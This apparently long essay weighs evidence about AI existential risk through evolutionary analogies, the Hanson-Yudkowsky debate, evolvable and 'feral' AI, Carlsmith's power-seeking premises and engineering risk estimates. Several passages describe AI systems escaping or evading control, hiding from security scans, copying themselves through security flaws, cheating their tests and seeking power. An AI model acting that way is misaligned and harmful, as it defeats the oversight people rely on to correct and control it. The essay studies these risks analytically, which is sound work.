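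Some philosophers and engineers have argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce human-level AI. Shulman and Bostrom found a hidden premise in this argument, that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. Because of the selection effect, we can't use our own existence to rule out that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produces intelligence.

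They therefore looked for evidence that observers would not be guaranteed to find. Octopuses can use tools and remember what they learn, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. Since we could have existed without clever octopuses, their intelligence suggests that evolution can produce considerable intelligence from a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck. In slides on the same subject, Shulman notes that human intelligence could still have been hard to evolve, either because the step from a crow's or chimpanzee's abilities to ours was improbable or because the shared ancestor had an unusually promising kind of brain.

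The hard-steps model also limits how much luck could have occurred recently. If human intelligence was the last of five hard steps, the other four could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5%. But this doesn't limit how hard the final step was.

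Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems within a year. Their estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though their inputs imply about 10³⁴ for the lower figure. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. They expected shortcuts to reduce the requirement greatly, but could not say whether by five orders of magnitude or 25.

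Engineers have since made this estimate largely irrelevant to whether AI is feasible. By 2026, without repeating evolution, they had trained neural networks that could do much of the work of programmers and mathematicians. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom could reasonably worry that a clever animal's brain might be like a chess program, excellent within its limits but impossible to extend. We can now test AI systems directly to see how far their abilities extend. Recent progress is also much better evidence than the fossil record about how soon engineers will close any remaining gaps.

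The selection effect remains, however, because the success of AI does not show that intelligence evolves easily. Engineers trained these systems on vast amounts of human writing, which is the product of an intelligence that had already evolved. AI could therefore be fairly easy for people to build even if human intelligence was extremely unlikely to evolve.

### How likely and how harmful

These calculations all concern how likely something is to arise, not what it does afterwards. Early life transformed Earth's air and oceans, and would have done so whether its origin was almost inevitable or a one-in-a-trillion accident. Its effects can also mislead us about how likely it was, because if the first successful organisms prevent any others from appearing, we will see only one origin even if life arises easily.

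The same distinction limits what we can learn from evolution about AI risk. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly everything this century, and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk by this route is 1.9%. If such AI were certain to arrive, the risk would rise only to 2%, whereas keeping the 95% and raising the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 20% would raise the risk to 19%. Shulman and Bostrom's argument bears only on whether such AI will arrive, which recent progress has already made less uncertain. Treating the first self-copying molecule as a picture of AI taking over is a claim about the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, and Kipping's 13 to 1 result is not evidence for or against that claim.

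## Comparing AI with the major transitions in evolution

People who compare AI with the first self-copying molecule are arguing by analogy. An analogy can be good evidence, but it works differently from a base rate and is easier to misuse. Researchers have used the same evolutionary history to predict that AI will replace people, that it will stay under our control like livestock, and that it will merge with us.

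### What makes an analogy evidence

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets probably have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun and obey the law of gravity, and some have moons. These similarities are real, but they are hardly evidence of life, because they do little to explain why the Earth is inhabited. In the 1930s the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann had a better analogy. He was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for muscle spasms when he noticed that one of them, now known as pethidine, made mice hold their tails in an S shape, an effect previously seen only with morphine. The compound also resembled morphine chemically, so Schaumann guessed that it might relieve pain as well, and it did.

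The philosopher Mary Hesse explained the difference in the 1960s. When we compare a familiar case with a new one, some features are shared, some are known to differ, and some we have not yet compared. The shared features support a prediction about the unknown ones only if the two are causally connected in the familiar case. Paul Bartha later added that no known difference should be likely to break that connection in the new case. Reid's analogy failed the first condition, while Schaumann's met both, since whatever morphine does to a mouse's nerves could plausibly explain the tail reaction as well as the pain relief.

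Unlike an analogy, which can rest on a single case, a base rate needs several. Schaumann had good reason to test his compound for pain relief, but he could not have said that it had an 80% chance of working, because he did not know what proportion of compounds with the same effect on mice relieved pain.

### Yudkowsky's two precedents

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded system would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

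Yudkowsky saw history as a series of processes that search for designs that work. For about nine billion years after the Big Bang, he wrote, there was no such process. Some stars burned longer than others, but they did not pass this quality on. Then a molecule appeared that could copy itself. If it had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming and made ten billion copies, its pattern would have become ten billion times as common, but Yudkowsky thought the copying errors mattered far more. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they spread and produced further variants. For the first time, a search was building on its own results, and nobody could have predicted organisms such as squirrels by extending earlier trends.

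His second case was the human brain. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Humans broke the earlier trend once they could pass skills on through language and writing. A brain alone was not enough, because whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies.

Yudkowsky expected AI to cause another break. Natural selection has rarely improved how it works (sexual reproduction is one exception), and scientists still have much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI system that could rewrite its own code would be able to improve its own ability to make improvements.

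Yudkowsky took what he called a "weak inside view" of these cases, tracing causes instead of trying to get a frequency. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understand all its parts, and students can predict how long their homework will take from past homework. For something new, Yudkowsky thought, one can only trace the causes and draw rough conclusions where the arguments are lopsided. For example, human engineers produced Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He concluded that progress should speed up if minds a million times faster took over their work, but would not say by how much.

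By Hesse's standard, the analogy has a plausible causal link, since the accumulation of improvements explains why both life and human technology became complex. But the first replicator had no competitors, as Yudkowsky pointed out, whereas a self-improving AI system would appear among people, companies and other AI systems that were also accumulating improvements. This is a reason to doubt that one system would take over, but not that change would accelerate.

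### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson disliked the contrast between surface analogies and deep causes. He argued that any comparison relies on an abstraction, which keeps some details and leaves out the rest. For example, a hammer's colour matters to someone decorating a wall, while its weight and volume matter to someone packing a toolbox. He preferred abstractions that economists had tested for decades on many kinds of growth over ones Yudkowsky had devised himself. Yudkowsky replied that we know to consider weight and volume only because we can imagine packing the box, so choosing an abstraction already requires causal reasoning.

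Both points are sound, but economists tested their abstractions on economies where people did the inventing. The Lucas critique is a reason to ask whether the same patterns would hold if AI did the inventing.

Hanson's own abstraction was the growth mode, a long period in which the human population or economy doubles at a fairly steady rate. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives the figures for foraging and farming, and Econlib (2008) quotes the article's figures for industry and what might follow.

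| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | About 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 200 years ago | About 15 years | About 60-fold |
| Next mode, if it resembles the last two | Unknown | A week to a month | 60- to 250-fold |

The last row is slightly inconsistent. Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives doubling times of three months and about three weeks. A doubling time of one week would require growth almost 800 times as fast.

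Hanson expected such a change within about a century, and thought it would take only a few years once it began. So he also predicted a huge break with present trends. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether a single AI system would cause it and leave everyone else behind. He accepted that the first form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals. But farmers and industrialists gained much less of an advantage over one another, he argued, because information leaked easily between them.

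Hanson also cited an earlier self-improving project that failed. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it did not become vastly more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky found the comparison astonishing, because Engelbart's tools could not redesign the minds of the people using them. This difference weakens the analogy for AI systems that do their own research.

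### What so few cases can show

Hanson's three growth modes provide only two increases in speed, one 60-fold and one 250-fold. If the next increase comes from the same process, it is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three. So even if the theory of growth modes is right, there is only a one-in-three chance that the next increase will fall between 60-fold and 250-fold.

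The data are also thin. Hanson calculated the doubling time for foragers from two numbers, a population of about 10,000 two million years ago and one of about 4 million when farming began, and assumed steady growth in between. If the first number was really 100,000, the doubling time becomes about 375,000 years, and growth under farming was about 420 times as fast as under foraging, instead of 250 times. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data from before farming and from early farming "pretty poor". A commenter under *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubts that advanced statistics reveal more about such data than informal argument does.

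Hanson acknowledged the weakness. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes him as saying that the forecast holds only if a new transition is likely to resemble the old ones. During the debate, he put the probability that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

Yudkowsky had only two cases, and he chose them because they broke earlier trends. To learn how often a new way of searching for designs breaks a trend, we would also need to count the ones that changed little. Animal brains are an example, since they existed for hundreds of millions of years before any of them produced a technology. Hanson made the related objection that if changes in the optimising process drive growth, the largest jumps in the record should coincide with them. He listed five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to animals 0.6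 billion years ago. Perhaps two were improvements to natural selection of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, and none was the arrival of a new optimiser. Fossils are a poor record of such changes, as Hanson admitted, so this counts only slightly against Yudkowsky.

Both of them made predictions that turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an intelligent system by hand, and Hanson guessed that copies of human brains running on computers would come first. Companies instead trained neural networks on human writing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions, judges that Hanson probably did a little better. Several companies now have similar AI systems, which fits Hanson's view that information leaks, and no single system has suddenly overtaken all the others. But AI became capable much sooner than Hanson expected when he deferred to researchers who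 thought success was many decades away. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that neural networks scaled and generalised faster than his position in the debate implied.

Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's main prediction has been fully tested. The world economy is not doubling every few months, but Hanson allowed a century for that. AI systems can now do much of a programmer's work, including work on AI, so part of Yudkowsky's feedback loop exists. But people still decide which systems to train, and they still supply the chips. We therefore have more evidence about how AI reached its present abilities than about what would happen if it no longer needed people to improve it.

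### The major transitions

Biologists have a more precise idea of a break in the history of life. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set it out in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). A major transition changes what evolves as a unit or how organisms pass on hereditary information. After many of these transitions, things that used to reproduce independently could do so only as part of a larger whole. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight:

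- self-copying molecules came together inside compartments
- separate genes joined to form chromosomes
- DNA and proteins took over the work that RNA had done alone
- simple cells gave rise to cells with a nucleus
- sexual populations evolved from asexual ones
- single-celled organisms gave rise to animals, plants and fungi
- solitary animals formed colonies in which most members do not breed
- primate groups became human societies with language

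The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' energy, were bacteria that lived on their own, but mitochondria now reproduce only inside other cells. Worker honeybees rarely breed and help their queen breed instead. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes such events as changes to the units of evolution themselves.

The list does not include farming or industry, and it starts after the first self-copying molecule. Only the last transition, to human societies, clearly overlaps with the cases Hanson and Yudkowsky used. People who cite "the transitions" in an argument about AI may therefore mean quite different events.

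### How AI could evolve

Natural selection does not require DNA or even living things. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich quote the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it, from 1970. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to inherit those differences. Software can meet all three. In the 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts how programs that Ray had not designed emerged. Shorter ones that copied themselves faster soon spread. Then parasites appeared that used other programs' code to reproduce, followed by programs that exploited the parasites.

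Szathmáry has since applied these ideas to AI with the biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Their 2026 paper *Evolvable AI* warns of AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use could evolve. It distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and whatever traits help them spread become more common, whether or not anyone wants them.

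They think current research is moving from the first towards the second. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests it. Successful versions become the parents of later ones, and some changes make the agents better at modifying code.

An ecosystem of this kind could be dangerous even if the systems were not very intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. AI systems that copied themselves efficiently would eventually use resources that people need. They could also evolve much faster than organisms, because they could pass on what they had learned and design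 improvements instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. An AI system might work out which ability it lacked, then find the code for it elsewhere.

### Why containment may select for resistance

Müller and colleagues also argue that any imperfect attempt to control an evolving system will favour the variants best able to evade it. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading across the internet, and ten of them have a change that hides them from security scans. Each scan removes 99% of the visible copies and none of the hidden ones.

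| After | Visible copies | Hidden copies | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scans | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| One scan | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Two scans | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Three scans | 1 | 10 | 91% |

The scans have removed all but 11 of the million copies. But if the survivors multiply, the same scan will miss nearly all their descendants. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and insects to pesticides, in much the same way.

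The mechanism is real, but Müller and colleagues go too far in suggesting that control must be 100% effective. If no copies had been hidden and no new variant had appeared, a few more scans would probably have removed them all. Imperfect control can work if each copy leaves, on average, fewer than one surviving copy, and if the control acts before resistance arises. Health workers eradicated smallpox even though many people were never vaccinated. The virus never evolved a way around the vaccine. The danger from AI would depend on how quickly resistant variants appeared, and systems that could redesign themselves might produce them very quickly.

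### Boudry and Friederich's reply

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies already meets Lewontin's conditions and will favour selfish AI systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that the conditions may be met, but point out that these are only minimum requirements. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In a clearly Darwinian process, offspring closely resemble their parents, change comes in small steps, and nobody plans it. AI developers make large, deliberate changes, copy ideas from unrelated systems, and choose which systems to keep. This is more like breeding dogs or wheat than evolution in the wild, and breeders can select for obedience.

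Boudry developed the argument in the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and condensed it into a 2026 letter to *PNAS* titled *Domesticated, not feral*. He notes that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine reproduce, and that none of the agents copies itself in the wild. He compares the many users who modify AI systems for their own purposes to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who created today's breeds without a central plan. Some users may breed harmful systems, but the harm then comes from human intentions rather than blind selection.

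Müller and colleagues think the comparison with livestock is falsely reassuring. Farmers selected for milk or wool, and neither makes an animal better at escaping control. AI developers select for intelligence, which might help a system escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The example shows that skill need not bring a desire for power, but it is weak evidence about agents that can write code and use the internet, because a chess program acts only on a chessboard.

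*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic faults. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. But the danger is that a hidden trait may help a system pass the breeder's test. Suppose a developer has 1,000 agents, 100 of which exploit flaws in the test. Half of these reach the top score, compared with 5% of the honest ones. If the developer keeps only the top scorers, 50 of the 95 survivors, or 53%, are cheats. If the developer copies the survivors back up to 1,000 and repeats the test, cheats make up 92% of the new survivors. This does not make the agents selfish or able to reproduce on their own, but it shows that a developer can control every act of reproduction and still breed for cheating.

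A species can adapt to living with people without obeying them, but the word "domesticated" can hide this distinction. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually equate domestication with human control, although domestic species have arisen from a wider range of relationships. For example, many researchers think dogs descend from wolves that began to live near human camps before anyone bred them.

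### What happens if AI goes feral

Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing freely in the wild would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing them. They disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have exploited security flaws to do so without authorization. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but think they could allow evolution to begin. Boudry thinks dangerous drives would take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection to develop. AI systems do not have to evolve by small random mutations, however, which makes his estimate less reassuring.

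They also disagree about the consequences. Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and decades of computer viruses have caused no true catastrophe. He expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. But he and Friederich had earlier pointed out that most computer viruses do not mutate, so their record mostly covers programs that cannot evolve. Parasites also sometimes wipe out their hosts, especially if they can live on other species. A skin fungus has probably driven about 90 amphibian species to extinction. An AI system that relied on people to keep its machines running would have a reason to spare them, but one that could do this itself could survive without them.

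Boudry accepts that humans are an exception to his rule about predators, because they wiped out several kinds of large animal. But he says this pitted a uniquely intelligent species against some large, dumb ones, whereas feral AI systems would have to compete with benign, domesticated AI systems. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them. Escaped AI systems might likewise stay fairly docile for some time. How long would depend on whether docility helped or hindered their spread.

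Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle has often led people to ignore the benefits of a technology, as with nuclear power, but he accepts that a truly catastrophic risk might justify special caution. Their dispute is about how to act under uncertainty and has no bearing on how probable the ecosystem scenario is.

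### Humans and AI as one individual

The major transitions can also suggest that people and AI might merge. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that people and AI could come to depend on each other so much that natural selection acts on the two as a unit. People already let AI influence what they see, choose and believe. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) compares the possible result to the origin of complex cells.

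Growing dependence on AI would not be enough for a major transition. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, says that children would also have to inherit the interactions between people and AI that affect how well they survive and reproduce. He thinks this would be easy to arrange, because parents already pass on their genes and someone would only need to copy the algorithms from the parents' AI devices to their child's. If some combinations of person and AI led to more surviving children, and those children inherited similar combinations, the combinations would evolve.

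AI companies today usually give all their customers the same new model, whatever their parents used, so differences between families would not last long enough for selection to act on them. Selection would also need many human generations of 25 years or more, while companies replace their models within months. Rainey shows how such a transition could begin, but not that it could keep pace with other changes in AI.

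Hochberg told heise online that a transition of this kind would be "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening". In earlier transitions, the parts often lost some autonomy but formed more complex and stable wholes, such as insect colonies. If humans became the parts, the success of the whole would be little comfort, since few people would choose to live as workers in even a thriving honeybee colony. A merger that permanently deprived people of control over their future could be an existential catastrophe even if the new individual flourished.

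### One event, three predictions

The origin of mitochondria can support all three predictions. Two organisms became one, which looks like a merger. The host cell took over most of the bacterium's genes and now largely controls its reproduction, which looks like domestication. The new cells' descendants include every animal and plant, while biologists have found no survivors from the stages in between, which looks like replacement. Someone who settles on one of these readings still has to decide whether people correspond to the host or the bacterium.

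| Prediction | What would have to be true of AI |
|---|---|
| Replacement | AI systems reproduce without human control and compete with people for resources |
| Domestication | People control which systems reproduce and can detect the traits that matter |
| Merger | Children inherit particular combinations of person and AI, and these affect how many descendants they have |

Mitochondria would have evolved in the same way whichever of the three predictions about AI is right, so their origin is equally probable under each, and the likelihood ratio between any two is 1. The comparison supports one prediction over another only if we have other evidence that the relevant causes are at work in AI.

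Someone could try to turn the eight transitions into a reference class by counting how often the older form disappeared. It probably disappeared in the first three, since no known organism still lives as free self-copying molecules, as separate genes without chromosomes, or as cells that use RNA alone. Bacteria, asexual organisms, single-celled organisms, solitary insects and other primates all survive, so the older form did not disappear in the last five. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome, puts the chance that the older form disappears at 40% using all eight transitions and 14% using only the last five.

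Neither figure is a reasonable estimate of the risk from AI. The list contains only transitions that succeeded, and Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not choose them to show what happens to older forms. The events also differ so much that adding or removing one changes the result without providing evidence about AI. A few solitary bees surviving would also count as survival here, though a similar fate for humanity could be an existential catastrophe.

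### Conditions to watch

The analogy is more useful for deciding what to look for. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check a system for five properties:

- It can create copies or new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It can vary, for example by rewriting itself or combining with other models.
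- Something, such as test scores or success in avoiding detection, decides which versions spread.
- It has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or other means.

They also want developers to record each system's ancestry and to prevent it from buying its own computing power or deploying itself without supervision. Developers could follow these rules without predicting whether AI will resemble a virus, a dog or a mitochondrion.

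According to Boudry, the Darwin Gödel Machine already has inheritance, variation and selection, but people set the tests and its agents do not reproduce in the wild. If its developers gave the agents the money and permission to rent servers for copies of themselves, people could lose control of the agents' reproduction even if the agents became no more intelligent.

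## Breaking the risk into steps and modelling it

Nobody has seen AI systems permanently take power from humanity, but several things would have to happen first, and there is evidence about some of them. When an accident is too rare to count, engineers divide it into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities. Some of their estimates for spacecraft and nuclear reactors are now old enough to compare with what happened.

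### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines one route to existential catastrophe by 2070, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They would also make plans and understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last two columns of the table show how his final answer changes if the probability of one premise changes by ten percentage points and the others stay the same.

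| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Answer if ten points higher | Answer if ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
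| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% (at 100%) | 4.6% |

These changes have little effect individually but a large effect together. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by ten percentage points gives an overall risk of 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though the report still gives the old figures for the premises.

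The division is useful because evidence can bear on one premise at a time. The first two premises look much more likely to be true in 2026 than they did in 2021, since companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Setting both to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives an overall estimate of 9.9%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently. For example, it separates whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems from whether they will seek power. Researchers can test both questions on existing systems. Carlsmith's fifth premise has the least evidence, because only a very serious loss of control would test it.

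### Dependent steps and missing routes

Multiplying is correct if each probability really does take the earlier steps into account. People find this hard, and often give each step the probability it would have on its own. Suppose there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is inherently hard to control. If it is, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each step then has a probability of 34%, and someone who treated the three as independent would get 0.34³, or about 4%. The correct answer is

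0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1³ ≈ 22%

If the first step happens, it is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the other two much more probable. Carlsmith avoids the error in principle by using conditional probabilities, but he warns that it may be hard to imagine properly what one would believe if the earlier premises had come true.

The calculation can also be wrong because it omits catastrophes that don't follow the listed steps. For example, scientists might build power-seeking systems out of curiosity, without the strong incentives described in the second premise. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also set aside catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. If those had a separate 3% chance, the total would rise from about 5% to about 8%.

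Both errors usually make an estimate too low. A long list of steps can do the same, because people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. Six steps at 80% each give only 26%. The same reluctance makes an estimate too high if the steps are things that must go right to avoid catastrophe. If survival depends on six things and each has an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. As a check, Carlsmith regrouped his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this was weak evidence, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

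### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

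When the shuttle programme ended in 2011, two of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, had killed their crews (Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003). The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate had been right.

The managers had a base rate and rejected it. A safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair failure rate for a mature design, and that very careful inspection might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier flights had carried no people, so the Shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Crewed rockets may well get more careful inspection, but that difference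 had to cut the risk about 4,000-fold to get from two rockets that each fail 1 time in 50 to the managers' figure, and the officials had no evidence that it did.

The engineers were also too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013) describes how NASA used 30 years of flights and its final risk model to recalculate the risk at successive points in the programme. The results were about 1 in 10 per flight for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. At 1 in 10, the chance of safely completing the 24 flights before Challenger was 8%. The risk fell in steps and sometimes rose, for example when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance.

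Both accidents followed warnings. On several flights before Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the engineers had not designed the seals to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was happening that nobody understood. Foam had also broken off the fuel tank on many launches before a piece fatally damaged Columbia's wing. In each case NASA had counted the earlier flights as successes, although they were also evidence of how a flight could fail.

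### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the risk of catastrophic failure in a complex machine (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). This kind of calculation, called probabilistic risk assessment, relies on two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a first fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two independent faults if the accident needs both, and adds them as an approximation if either is enough.

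The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so the expected number of accidents at that rate was 0.7. There had been three since the study, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, and the Fukushima accident damaged three reactors. The chance of three or more accidents at the predicted rate is about 4%.

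This comparison is a little unfair, because the study analysed two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. American reactors have run for roughly 4,800 reactor-years since 1975 with one core-damage accident. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident in that time is about 21%. The American record is consistent with the estimate, but it is too short to distinguish a rate of 1 in 20,000 from one of 1 in 5,000. In 1978, a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's figures were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty.

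The study was better at identifying what could go wrong. It found that smaller leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. The accident at Three Mile Island began when a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

It was weaker on events that disable several safety systems together. In March 1975, a few months before the final report came out, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned through cables that served many of the safety systems. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors. Suppose each of two generators fails in 1 emergency out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 out of 10,000. But if 1 emergency in 1,000 is a flood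 that stops both, the probability of losing both is about eleven times as high, and buying better generators will hardly reduce it.

Experience improved both technologies. After Three Mile Island, American companies trained operators better and began to share reports of minor incidents, and no US power reactor has had core damage since. The same could happen with AI for failures that people survive and correct. Carlsmith expects many of these, and counts them as a main reason why his fourth and fifth premises might be false. But NASA knew that its seals were eroding and corrected the fault only after losing a crew. After a permanent loss of control over AI, there would be no later chance to apply the lesson.

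### Igniting the atmosphere

Occasionally a theory settles a question about risk when there are no past cases to count. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing enough energy to ignite the rest of the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the heated air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a 1946 report, after the first bombs had exploded. They chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger and found that the energy losses exceeded the gains at any temperature. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

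Physicists working on the same kind of problem later made a serious mistake. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers at Los Alamos understood the underlying physics well, but they neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

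### When a tiny probability is not believable

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to support a general argument. If a report concludes that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, that is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

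The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million. The total is only slightly higher, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

To show that one in 1,000 is not too pessimistic, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 biomedical papers in every 1,000 would be retracted if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. They also note that 1–2% of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, although the people who calculate them know that lives are at stake. They say an argument can fail in three places. The calculation may contain a slip, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team used imperial units and another metric. The model may omit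 something, as with Castle Bravo. Or the theory behind the model may be wrong. In the nineteenth century, before anyone knew about radioactivity, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old.

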